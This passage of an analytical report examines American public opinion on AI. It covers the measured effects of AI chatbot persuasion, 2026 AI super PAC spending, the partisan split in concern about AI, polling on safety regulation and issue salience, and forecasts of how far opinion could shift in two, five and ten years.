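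A campaign might move opinion further by reaching the same people repeatedly. If each conversation had a separate lasting effect of 1.9 points, 12 conversations would move a person about 23 points, and a campaign that held 12 conversations with each of 10% of adults would move the average by 2.3 points. That assumes no diminishing returns, which is very unlikely given how much less well-informed people moved at Harvard. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test repeated conversations. The closest evidence is from Velez and colleagues, who found that people who encountered the covert argument more often moved no further, though passing mentions are weak evidence about the effect of a second conversation.

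These are points on an agreement scale, not percentage points of supporters. Suppose three people rate a licensing law at 20, 45 and 80 out of 100, and a conversation adds ten points to each rating. The average rises by ten points, and the share of supporters, meaning people above the midpoint, rises from a third to two thirds. If the middle person had started at 30, the average would still have risen by ten points, but nobody would have changed sides.

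The experiment on basic income gives a rough way to convert a shift in average opinion into a change in support. An open conversation moved people by 0.49 on a five-point scale, or about 12 points out of 100, and raised support for the side it argued for by 21 percentage points. At that rate, a campaign that reached 10% of adults with an AI persuader would add about 2.2 percentage points to the share of supporters at first and 0.3 points after ten months. The same shift in opinion would add fewer supporters on an issue where few people are near the middle.

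Reach is the hardest of the three numbers to raise. Ten per cent of American adults is 27 million people, and 14 minutes with each comes to 6.3 million hours, which would occupy about 3,000 canvassers full time for a year without a break between conversations. AI removes the labour cost, but someone still has to get 27 million people to take part. Reading an argument takes less time, and in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a written message from a model had roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation with that model. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online material varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is, so a mediocre video with a huge audience could easily have more effect overall than a very persuasive chatbot that few people talk to.

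The companies that run widely used chatbots have a stake in what people think of AI, and they already have a large audience. The result on covert persuasion suggests that they would achieve little by using chatbots to persuade people covertly. If half of American adults used a chatbot that slipped in arguments the way Velez and colleagues' did, support for a policy would shift by about half a point, and outsiders could detect the bias by comparing the chatbot's answers over time. Training a model to be persuasive, instead of just instructing it, might achieve more, but Velez and colleagues did not test that.

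Campaigns can partly make up for fading effects through timing. A campaign that peaks in the last week before a referendum needs its effect to last only a few days, so the "immediately" columns apply. The later columns, where the effects are close to zero, are the relevant ones for a group that wants the public to hold a different view of AI in 2031.

### Two sides, both with money

These estimates assume that only one side is campaigning. If one campaign reaches 10% of adults and its equally skilful opponent reaches 8%, the immediate net change is 0.02 × 12.9, or about a quarter of a point. Kalla and Broockman's average effect of zero comes from general elections, in which two well-funded sides usually campaign against each other.

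Two sides in the United States now fund campaigns over AI policy, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms. One network, Leading the Future, favors light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, favors stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic.

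Leading the Future and Public First fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and ran in the Democratic primary for a House seat in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a defeat for the message.

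By the autumn both networks had become more cautious. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) counted $50.7 million spent in the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores (slightly less than Stan's later figures). By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge attributes this to the networks realising how unpopular AI was. Another possibility is that donors gain more influence over future legislation by backing candidates who are certain to win.

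In the largest exception, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost, as did most Republicans either network backed. A bad year for Republicans would explain much of this even if AI played no part. Altman, whose company's president is one of the main donors, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

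These totals leave out races for state office, where super PACs on both sides have also been spending (Chenoweth, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). They also leave out money for persuasion unrelated to candidates. Sledge reports that Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First on condition that it does not spend the money on elections.

The $79 million that AI super PACs spent on Congress is small next to what it would cost to move the whole public. It comes to about 29 cents per American adult. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants around £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a 14-minute conversation. At that price, 27 million conversations would cost about £76 million in payments alone, which is more in dollars than the super PACs spent, and would leave the average opinion 0.2 points higher ten months later.

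## Will party politics push opinion on AI one way or split it?

Party leaders already have an audience and can repeat a message for years, whereas campaigns have to pay for an audience and their effects mostly fade within weeks. If supporters follow their leaders, opinion on AI could move further than any advertising budget would allow. Whether opinion moves nationally depends on whether the two parties' leaders push it in the same direction.

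### Following leaders, or following events

Most people have little time for policy, so on a question they haven't thought about they may borrow the answer of a politician they trust. The political scientist John Zaller gave the best-known account of this in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that people first have to hear a message, which happens more often to those who follow politics. People then accept the message unless it clashes with their existing loyalties, and they answer pollsters based on whatever comes to mind. Those who follow politics closely are more supportive than others of a position that leaders of both parties share, and more divided than others when the leaders disagree.

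In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used panel surveys to test whether voters choose politicians for their policies or adopt the policies of politicians they already support. He found that people who learned a candidate's position more often kept the candidate and adopted the policy than switched to a candidate who agreed with them.

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro give events and information a larger role. In *The Rational Public* (1992), they studied fifty years of American polls and argued that collective opinion usually changes in ways that make sense given the news at the time. They also found that different groups, including supporters of the two parties, tend to move in the same direction. So supporters of the two parties should move roughly in parallel if events drive opinion, and apart if rival leaders do.

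Party politics can push opinion one way or split it. Some of the best evidence that voters follow their party comes from Denmark, where the main centre-right parties reversed their positions on two welfare issues in 2010 and 2011, in the middle of a panel survey. *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (2021) reports that supporters changed their own views when their party did. Slothuus and Petersen, in *Political Parties as Opinion Leaders*, found that these shifts were about as large as those in experiments where researchers tell people their party's position. But Slothuus's earlier study, *When Can Political Parties Lead Public Opinion?*, looked at a Danish party that changed its argument on a prominent issue and found that even strong supporters did not follow the party line uncritically.

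American opinion on striking Syria shows how large the shift can be. In 2013 President Obama proposed missile strikes after a chemical attack, and a *Washington Post* and ABC News poll found 22% of Republicans in favour. In April 2017 President Trump ordered strikes after another chemical attack, and 86% of Republicans approved. Support among Democrats barely changed, from 38% to 37%. The cases differ a little, since the first poll was about a proposal and the second about a completed strike. It is also unclear whether Republicans were adopting Trump's view or trusting him to carry out a policy they would not have trusted Obama with. The same uncertainty affects the polls on AI.

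### When the parties divide: climate change

Climate change shows how a partisan split affects national opinion. In 1997, about 48% of Americans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun, with almost no difference between the parties. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about four in ten Republicans. The national figure had reached about 61%, but it fell to about 50% over the next two or three years and has been near 60% in most years since 2016.

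On climate change, Democrats moved about 30 points in 11 years, faster than the country moved on same-sex marriage, but the national figure for climate gained only about 12 points in two decades. Political leaders had divided before the public did. Members of Congress were already voting along party lines on the environment in the mid-1990s, and Republican leaders opposed the Kyoto climate treaty that the Clinton administration signed. Other things also mattered, such as the recession that began in 2008, which probably made some people less willing to worry about the climate.

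### The parties have changed places on AI

Republicans' and Democrats' answers to Pew's question on whether AI makes them more concerned than excited moved in parallel, then diverged. Most of the figures come from Anderson and Bishop (2025), *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, and those for 2026 come from Roser. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as its supporters.

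| Survey | Democrats | Republicans | More concerned party |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 31% | about 46% | Republicans, by about 15 points |
| July–August 2023 | 46% | about 59% | Republicans, by about 13 points |
| June 2025 | 51% | 50% | Level |
| June 2026 | 56% | 49% | Democrats, by 7 points |

The 2021 Republican figure comes from the gap of about 15 points reported in Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing*, and the 2023 figure comes from the nine-point fall that Anderson and Bishop describe.

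Between 2021 and 2023, concern about AI rose by 15 points among Democrats and by about 13 among Republicans. Page and Shapiro would expect this of a public reacting to the same news. Over the next three years, concern rose by ten points among Democrats and fell by ten among Republicans, which looks much more like the effect of party politics.

The parties now differ by more than seven points on other questions. The table adds figures on confidence from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) and on jobs from a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Half Of Americans Now Afraid They’ll Lose Their Jobs To AI*. The figures on pace are from Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), and those on serious risks are from YouGov.

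| Answer in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (June) | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly (February) | 65% | 53% | 12 |
| Little or no confidence in government to regulate AI (February) | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Worried about AI taking a job in the household (June) | 61% | 47% | 14 |
| AI is developing too fast (September) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
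| The risks of AI are very serious (September) | 53% | 29% | 24 |

The two September polls have the widest gaps between the parties. The parties may have drawn further apart over the summer, but the polls' questions differ too much to tell. Whether AI is developing "too fast" is partly a judgement on the president, who opposes slowing it down. YouGov's volunteers may also follow politics more closely than most people, and Zaller's theory predicts that attentive people divide most.

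### Is it cue-taking, or a reaction to who governs?

Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI is the clearest case of people reacting to who is in office. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence. By February 2026, under Trump, the figures were 61% and 74%, so the gap between the parties swung by 29 points in two years. Many people were probably judging a different government rather than changing their view of AI. Answers about the executive branch jumped in the same way when Obama replaced Bush.

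Democrats still had faith in regulation itself. In a March 2025 Pew survey that Anderson and Bishop describe, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 33% trusted the EU and 54% trusted the United States.

The question about companies is a better test, because the companies did not change with the election. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats lacked confidence in them. By 2026, Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to lack confidence, a swing of 13 points. That is less than half the swing on government but still large, so the change of president cannot be the whole explanation unless people see the companies as allies of the government.

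Some evidence suggests that party politics can split opinion of AI companies. In a poll of company reputations by Axios and Harris, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Anthropic had a gap of only one point in 2026. The Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the government use them for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI sells similar products but had a very different relationship with the president. Anthropic was new to the poll in 2026, though, so nobody knows whether its gap would have been wider without the dispute.

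The idea that voters follow their party's leaders fits Republicans better than Democrats. Trump embraced the AI industry and argued that slowing down would help China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). His voters now give unusual weight to staying ahead of other countries, according to a Politico poll described in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). But Republican concern fell by nine points between August 2023 and June 2025, and the fall may have begun before Trump returned to office in January 2025. Pew asked the same question in August 2024, so the party figures from that survey would show whether it did.

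Democratic voters mostly moved before their leaders. Their concern rose by 20 points between 2021 and June 2025. As late as September 2026, Winsor (2026) complained in *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'* that Democratic leaders seemed reluctant to take up the fight over AI, though they were by then starting to. Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* that 21 possible presidential candidates nearly quadrupled their mentions of technology on X between January and mid-October. The count includes subjects such as phone bans in schools, and the research was for a non-profit that wants more regulation. Even so, the politicians seem to have been appealing to a concern that voters already had. Democratic voters may still have taken a cue from Trump, by moving away from whatever he supported.

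### Jobs, age and exposure

Democrats may have more to lose from AI. Bove (2026), in *AI anxiety is mostly a blue state problem*, reports that the American counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024. But if exposure explained the party gap, the gap should disappear when researchers compare people with similar jobs and schooling.

*The Politics of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research study, found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently in early 2026, but the difference vanished after adjusting for education. Democrats also thought they were more likely to lose their job to AI, and that gap did not disappear in the same way. Exposure can therefore explain who uses AI, but it does not explain well why Democrats are more afraid of it.

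Age explains a little more. Young adults lean Democratic, and their concern rose by 13 points between 2023 and 2026. If a quarter of Democrats are under 30 and their concern rose as much as other young people's, they account for about three points of the party's ten-point rise. Axios (2026) suggests both explanations, with young people's fears about entry-level jobs worrying Democrats and Trump's enthusiasm reassuring Republicans.

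### What would tell the explanations apart

The Danish design would work for AI if researchers had a panel survey already running when a leader changed position. A cheaper test is to tell a random half of a sample what Trump or a leading Democrat thinks about AI, then compare their answers with the other half's. That would show whether such cues can change people's opinions, but not whether they did between 2023 and 2026.

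Mills and Curi describe Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, as among the loudest supporters of state regulation of AI. If Republicans take cues from whoever is most prominent where they live, those in Florida should be warier of AI than similar Republicans elsewhere, but they should be about as wary if Republicans are reacting to having their own party in the White House.

A new president in January 2029 would provide the largest test of what drives partisan opinion on AI. Suppose a Democrat wins and keeps criticising the industry. If Democrats react mainly to who governs, their confidence in regulation should jump and their general worry may ease. If they mainly follow what their leaders say about AI, they should stay worried.

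### Why the country can stand still while the parties move

Opposite changes in the two parties can cancel out in the national figure, as those among younger and older adults did. Democrats and Republicans, including those who lean towards them, each make up a little under half of American adults. If each group is 47% of adults, their 10-point changes in opposite directions since 2023 add up to 0.47 × 10 − 0.47 × 10 = 0, and Pew's national figure was 52% in both years.

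Starting from the 2026 figures, and leaving everyone else's views unchanged, the same sum shows how much depends on the Republicans:

| What happens to concern | Democrats | Republicans | Change in the national figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties move further apart | 56% to 70% | 49% to 40% | +2 points |
| Only Democrats move | 56% to 70% | Stays at 49% | +7 points |
| Both parties move | 56% to 70% | 49% to 70% | +16 points |

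When the parties move in opposite directions, most of the movement cancels out in the national total. That balance might not last, because the Democratic figure can't rise forever and the Republican figure, which fell by only one point in the year to June 2026, could stop falling.

### Leaders who break with their side

Party leaders are less neatly divided on AI than on climate change, and Republicans are more openly split than Democrats. Republican congressional leaders twice failed to add a ban on state AI laws to must-pass bills, and Trump then pursued a light national framework by executive order (Toscano and Stone, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted against one such ban, according to Tech Brew. Politico's *Poll* (2026) quotes Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objecting that a provision from her fellow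 Republican Ted Cruz would override her state's protections.

Democrats have also disagreed among themselves about AI regulation. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 that his party's legislators had passed. He is now among the possible presidential candidates who talk about AI more often.

Trump's supporters don't simply follow him on AI either. In the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and Labow reports that only 31% of all adults approved of Trump's handling of AI. Even if everyone who approved were a Republican, about a third of Republicans would still not approve.

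Polls disagree on which party voters trust more on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes a *New York Times* and Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more. Mills and Curi cite a YouGov poll from the same month in which likely voters preferred Democrats. Labow found that 23% trusted Democrats, 21% trusted Republicans and 39% trusted neither. Because so many people are unsure which side to take, the 2028 primaries could matter more than anything the parties have said so far. If both nominees are wary of AI, national concern could rise. If they take opposite sides, opinion is more likely to follow the pattern of climate change, and each party's voters could shift a lot while the national average barely changes.

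## Is public support missing, or public attention?

Party politics may keep average national opinion on AI from changing, but most voters already support many AI policies, so passing them into law does not require opinion to change. Campaigners who spend their money on changing minds may therefore be working on the wrong problem.

Public support is clearest for safety standards. In late September 2026, a Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. A week earlier,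 CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

Democrats and Republicans mostly agree that the government should regulate AI. Labow found that about eight in ten adults think the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority, with similar shares in both parties. The agreement in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) is more surprising, because the parties had just switched places in their confidence in AI. Between late 2024 and August 2026, the share confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Yet in August 2026, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation.

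The answers are also fairly steady over time. The share of Americans who think the government is not doing enough to regulate AI was 69% in April 2025 and 74% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). When Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed mostly the same people twice in 2026, 65% and then 68% thought the government had done too little.

### Harder questions

Agreeing with a pollster that AI should be safe takes little effort. Of the 73% who were concerned about human survival, only about half (38% of all adults) were "very" concerned. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) found that 72% supported pausing or slowing AI so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully, again split evenly between strong and moderate support. Some of the moderate supporters had probably never thought about a pause until a pollster mentioned it.

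Nearly two thirds of Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so to them the phrase "even if it slows down AI development" describes a benefit rather than a drawback. A better test would mention a cost that respondents would have to pay, as a Politico poll on data centres did. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports that 37% would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50.

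In that example the price works against the AI industry, but safety rules could lose support in the same way. If stricter rules made a chatbot subscription more expensive or delayed a new medicine, some of the 86% would presumably stop supporting them.

Opponents of regulation most often warn of falling behind China. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety before innovation, while 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. It adds that nobody knows which of the two they would choose if they had to. Ortutay and Sanders give a partial answer. They report that slightly under half of adults rated competing with China as a very important aim for the government, while eight in ten said the same of human control.

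The closest thing to a test of wording comes from *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours AI regulation. In June 2026, the institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Two policies appeared in more than one pair, so the table shows how much their support depended on the alternative.

| Policy | Alternative on offer | Chose the policy | Chose the alternative |
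|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's, until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban on AI more powerful than today's, until research proves it safe | Mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban on local data centres | Data centres with AI safety rules | 38% | 47% |

The ban on more powerful AI won by 46 points against one alternative and lost by 45 against the other. A campaign could truthfully report either result as the level of public support for a ban. Many of the 63% who chose the ban seem to have been rejecting an unregulated industry.

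Support for oversight held up much better. The institute asked about it in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support for a formal review before a model's release was 65% when respondents could only support or oppose it, and 68% when the alternative was a lighter approach. Agree-or-disagree statements drew the most support, including 86% for one calling for a guaranteed "off switch" on the most powerful systems. Part of that lead probably comes from acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any reasonable-sounding statement, though people may also find an off switch more appealing than a review process.

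Like YouGov, the institute used an opt-in panel, and its age pattern looks as doubtful as YouGov's. Concern ran from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and over, a far wider gap than Pew found that month. The comparisons between wordings are more reliable than the percentages themselves, because the answers to every version came from the same pool of volunteers. But if the same people answered several versions, some will have tried to be consistent, which would make wording seem to matter less than it does.

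Randomised experiments on other policies suggest that a determined opponent could reduce support more than a change of wording could. In an experiment by Velez and colleagues, a single open conversation with a chatbot shifted support for basic income by 21 percentage points. A shift that large would cut support for safety standards from 66% to 45%, but only if every voter had the conversation, and most of the effect would probably fade within months.

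I would count on about two thirds of the public supporting mandatory safety standards, and far fewer supporting a ban. Two thirds is still more support than most laws have.

### How much people care

Polls show less evidence of public attention than of public support. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that tests messages for Democrats, ranked 39 issues by their importance to Americans in early 2026. Its report *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* puts AI 29th, but it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. Pew's measure of concern about AI barely changed between June 2025 and June 2026, so AI seems to have become more important to people without making them more worried.

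By the midterm elections in November 2026, it was still well behind the main issues. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives figures from an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, which asked adults which issues were among the most important to their vote:

| Issue | Share who named it |
|---|---|
| The economy | 85% |
| The cost of living | 84% |
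| Health care | 69% |
| The Iran war | 64% |
| Artificial intelligence | 35% |

More than a third of adults is a large share for an issue that ranked in the bottom third of Blue Rose's list nine months earlier. But the two measures are too different to show how far AI had climbed, and naming an issue was easy in the October poll. The five percentages add up to 337%, so the average person named more than three of the five issues.

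Far fewer people pick AI when a question makes them choose among issues. On election day, PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. The remaining three in ten were split among health care, immigration, the war, AI and everything else. Similarly, *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) found that about eight in ten voters wanted lower living costs to be among the new Congress's highest priorities.

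Voters answer differently when asked about AI alone. In a Fox News poll, registered voters called AI regulation urgent and ranked safeguards ahead of innovation. People can sincerely call something urgent when a pollster brings it up and then forget about it when they vote.

### Why attention moves faster than opinion

People need only a reminder to care more about a policy, but to change sides on it they have to decide that their old view was wrong, and may have to disagree with friends or their party. News coverage can remind millions of people in the same week, including those who already agree, whom a persuasion campaign would ignore.

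Attention is also easier to lose. A person can hold opinions on forty issues but can't make them all the top priority. A war or a jump in food prices can push AI down the list even if nobody's opinion of AI improves. *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, describes how attention can decline without a rival crisis. In his account, a public that discovers a problem is first alarmed and then enthusiastic about solving it. Interest fades as people realise what the solution would cost, though the problem is still there.

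AI may not follow that pattern, because it keeps making news and people encounter it at work. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. People are not especially good at predicting what they will care about, but they have some reason to expect this.

The public can also focus on a different part of the subject from the one a campaign cares about. In Quinnipiac's polls, opposition to a data centre in one's own community rose from 65% in March 2026 to 72% in September, and Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres became prominent in major midterm races. In the Politico poll, more people named electricity costs as their biggest concern (29%) than job losses (21%). Quinnipiac also found that 52% of respondents worried more about people misusing AI, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Anger about power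 bills gives candidates a good reason to oppose data centres but little reason to write rules for testing models.

### From majority opinion to law

Policy often follows public opinion, but far from always. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Page and Shapiro compared 357 significant changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 with government policy up to about a year after each change. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases, moved in the opposite direction in 22%, and did not change in 33%. Policy was most likely to move with opinion after large, stable changes on salient issues.

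A large majority does not guarantee a new law either. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed policy changes in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). When about 80% of the public favoured a change, the government adopted it within four years only about 43% of the time. Critics dispute the paper's better-known conclusion, that the rich have far more influence than average citizens, partly because the two groups usually want the same thing. The finding about large majorities does not depend on that conclusion. The American system gives opponents many chances to stop a bill, even a popular one.

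States do little better at following majority opinion. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared state laws with state opinion on 39 policies and found that policy matched the majority's view about half the time. An issue's salience was one of the strongest influences on whether the two matched.

A legislator who ignores a majority on a quiet issue will probably lose no votes, while one who ignores a company or donor may lose money. Ignoring voters becomes riskier if they are watching. The polls allow a rough estimate of how many people are watching now. If 86% of adults back safety standards and 35% count AI among their most important issues, at least 21% do both, since only 14% don't back the standards. That is a sizeable group, but most of them also named the economy, and few are likely to let AI persuade them to vote for a candidate they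 otherwise dislike.

The Senate's 2025 vote against a ban on state AI laws is a good example of policy matching public opinion while few voters were paying attention. The proposed ten-year ban was part of a large tax and spending bill. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that the Senate removed it in the last hours before the bill passed, with only one senator voting to keep it. A year later, the AI Policy Institute found that only 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI, while 50% would let states regulate it until Congress acts and 20% would let them do so indefinitely.

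Public opinion probably wasn't the main cause, however. AI was a minor issue for voters in 2025, and the provision was a small part of a huge bill. The opponents who mattered most were state legislators, state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, who stood to lose powers and had direct access to senators. They also had only to remove a provision, which is much easier than passing a law.

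Supporters of federal safety standards have the harder task. On September 29, 2026, President Trump announced that AI companies would oversee their own safety through voluntary measures, such as outside assessments of their models, instead of new federal rules. The AI Policy Institute had found that voters preferred required reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%. Quinnipiac published its 86% figure on September 30.

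## How much could opinion on AI move in two, five and ten years?

Americans' general feeling about AI is the best measure to forecast because pollsters have tracked it longest, though a safety law may not need that feeling to change. The forecasts here are for the share who tell Pew they are more concerned than excited about AI, which was 52% in June 2026. They are original estimates based on rates measured in past surveys and experiments, and nobody has tested them yet.

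### How far opinion usually moves

Opinion on most policy questions changes little. Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, collected 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters had asked more than once since 1935. On 58% of them, opinion never moved by as much as six points. Among 556 changes large enough to rule out sampling error, 44% were smaller than ten points, and only 13% reached 20 points, usually over many years.

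Those questions cover spans of very different lengths, so they can't give a rate for two or five years. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) provide one in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*. They took 63 opinions from the GSS, on subjects such as abortion, guns and the death penalty, and compared the 2018 figures with those from two, four, six and eight years earlier. They averaged the squared changes, and the typical change in the table is the square root of that average. The last two columns are calculated from it, assuming that changes follow a bell curve centred on zero.

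| Years between surveys | Typical change | Half of opinions moved less than | Nine in ten moved less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 points | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 4.8 points | 3.2 | 7.9 |
| 6 | 6.7 points | 4.5 | 11.0 |
| 8 | 6.7 points | 4.5 | 11.0 |

Some of the measured change is sampling error. If about 1,500 people answered each question each time, two surveys would typically differ by 1.8 points even if nobody had changed their mind. Those 1.8 points are a large part of the two-year figure.

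Sudden jumps in public opinion are rare. Smith's *Is There Real Opinion Change?* searched about 2,600 intervals of one or two years in the General Social Survey (GSS) up to 1991. Answers moved by ten points in one year or 15 in two in only 36 of them (1.4%). Events were the main cause of 14 of those jumps, mostly events abroad such as the Gulf War. Another ten came from the survey itself, usually from a change in the order of its questions.

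### The estimates

Each cell in the table gives a low, a middle and a high figure for how far one mechanism could move the national share, up or down. The change has about a 90% chance of exceeding the low figure, a 50% chance of exceeding the middle one and a 10% chance of exceeding the high one.

| Mechanism | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generational turnover | 0.1 / 0.3 / 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.7 / 1.3 | 0.3 / 1.3 / 2.7 |
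| Organised persuasion | 0 / 0.1 / 1.0 | 0 / 0.3 / 2.5 | 0 / 0.7 / 3.3 |
| Party cues | 0 / 0.6 / 4.7 | 0 / 1.5 / 6.6 | 0 / 3 / 8.9 |
| Events and direct experience | 0 / 2 / 12 | 1 / 4 / 15 | 1 / 8 / 20 |
| All four together | 0 / 2 / 13 | 1 / 4 / 17 | 1 / 9 / 22 |

The low figures for turnover project forward the opinions that young and old held in 2026, and the high figures those they held in 2024. The low figures are tiny because both young and old were more concerned in 2026 than the country as a whole, so new adults would raise the concerned share while deaths lowered it. The middle figures assume a ten-point gap between new adults and those who die, which moves the national figure by about 0.13 points a year. Smith cites a study by Davis in which turnover shifted 39 GSS items by an average of 13 points between 1972 and 1989, or nearly 0.8 a year, about three times the high figure here.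 But the adult population was changing faster then because the baby boomers were coming of age, and the generations differed more on the long-standing subjects in that study than they do on AI.

**Organised persuasion.** Ten months after one conversation with the best AI persuader, people's opinions have moved by an average of 1.9 points on a 100-point scale. By the rough conversion from the basic-income experiment, that would add about 3.3 percentage points to one side if every adult had the conversation. The effect depends on how many more people one side reaches than the other. The low figures assume the two sides cancel out. The middle figures assume one side has a lead of 2% of adults a year, which is more than five million conversations. The high figures assume a lead of 15% a year until everyone has had one conversation, and no gain from a second. All of them assume, generously, that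 whatever remains after ten months is permanent.

**Party cues.** Democrats and Republicans are each about 47% of adults, so the national change is 0.47 times the sum of the two parties' changes. The low figure is zero because these changes cancelled out between 2023 and 2026. The middle figures are based on climate change, where the national share rose about 0.6 points a year over two decades. Attributing half of that rise to the parties, which is a guess, gives 0.3 points a year.

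The high figures assume that one party moves and the other doesn't fully offset it. Concern among Democrats rose by five points in the latest year. Two more years at that rate, with no change among Republicans, would add 0.47 × 10 = 4.7 points. If concern among Democrats then reached 70% by 2031, the total rise would be 6.6 points. The ten-year figure assumes the parties move as they did on climate between 1997 and 2008, when Democrats rose by about 27 points and Republicans fell by about eight. That gives 0.47 × (27 − 8) = 8.9 points.

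**Events and direct experience.** The middle figures for two and five years, 2 and 4, come from the GSS rates above. Those rates include change from every mechanism, so they slightly overstate the part due to events.

The high figures depend on how often opinion jumps by ten points or more. Such jumps occurred in 1.4% of intervals in the GSS, but they have been more frequent on AI. Responses to Pew's question jumped once in under five years, and responses to two of Quinnipiac's questions jumped within 11 months. The estimate uses a rate of 10% a year, which lies between these records and is its least well-supported number. That rate implies a 19% chance of at least one jump within two years, 41% within five and 65% within ten.

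A little over half of Smith's 36 jumps were at least 12 points a year, and ten were above 15. So the chance of a jump of at least 12 points within two years is about one in ten (0.19 × 0.56). The chance of a jump above 15 points within five years is about the same (0.41 × 0.28). A 20-point shift in ten years would take one exceptional jump or two smaller ones in the same direction, large enough to allow for some fading.

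The middle figure for ten years is higher than the GSS rates suggest, because by then a jump is more likely than not. Strimling and colleagues provide a guide to its size. Of the 60 opinions they tracked between 2018 and 2021, 14 concerned subjects in the news, such as police violence after George Floyd's murder and free speech for people who advocate a military overthrow. Their results imply that these 14 typically moved by 8.4 points, compared with 4.6 for the other 46. Some of the movement in both groups is an effect of a change in survey method, because the GSS replaced face-to-face interviews with web questionnaires over the same period and its response rate fell from 60% to 17%.

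The total in the bottom row is the square root of the sum of the squares of the four figures above it, the usual rule for combining independent changes. Simply adding the figures would overstate the total, because independent mechanisms often push in opposite directions. For the ten-year middle figure, the calculation is √(1.3² + 0.7² + 3² + 8²) ≈ 9.

If opinion moved by the high estimates, Pew's share would be between 39% and 65% after two years, 35% and 69% after five, and 30% and 74% after ten.

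### Which mechanism does most

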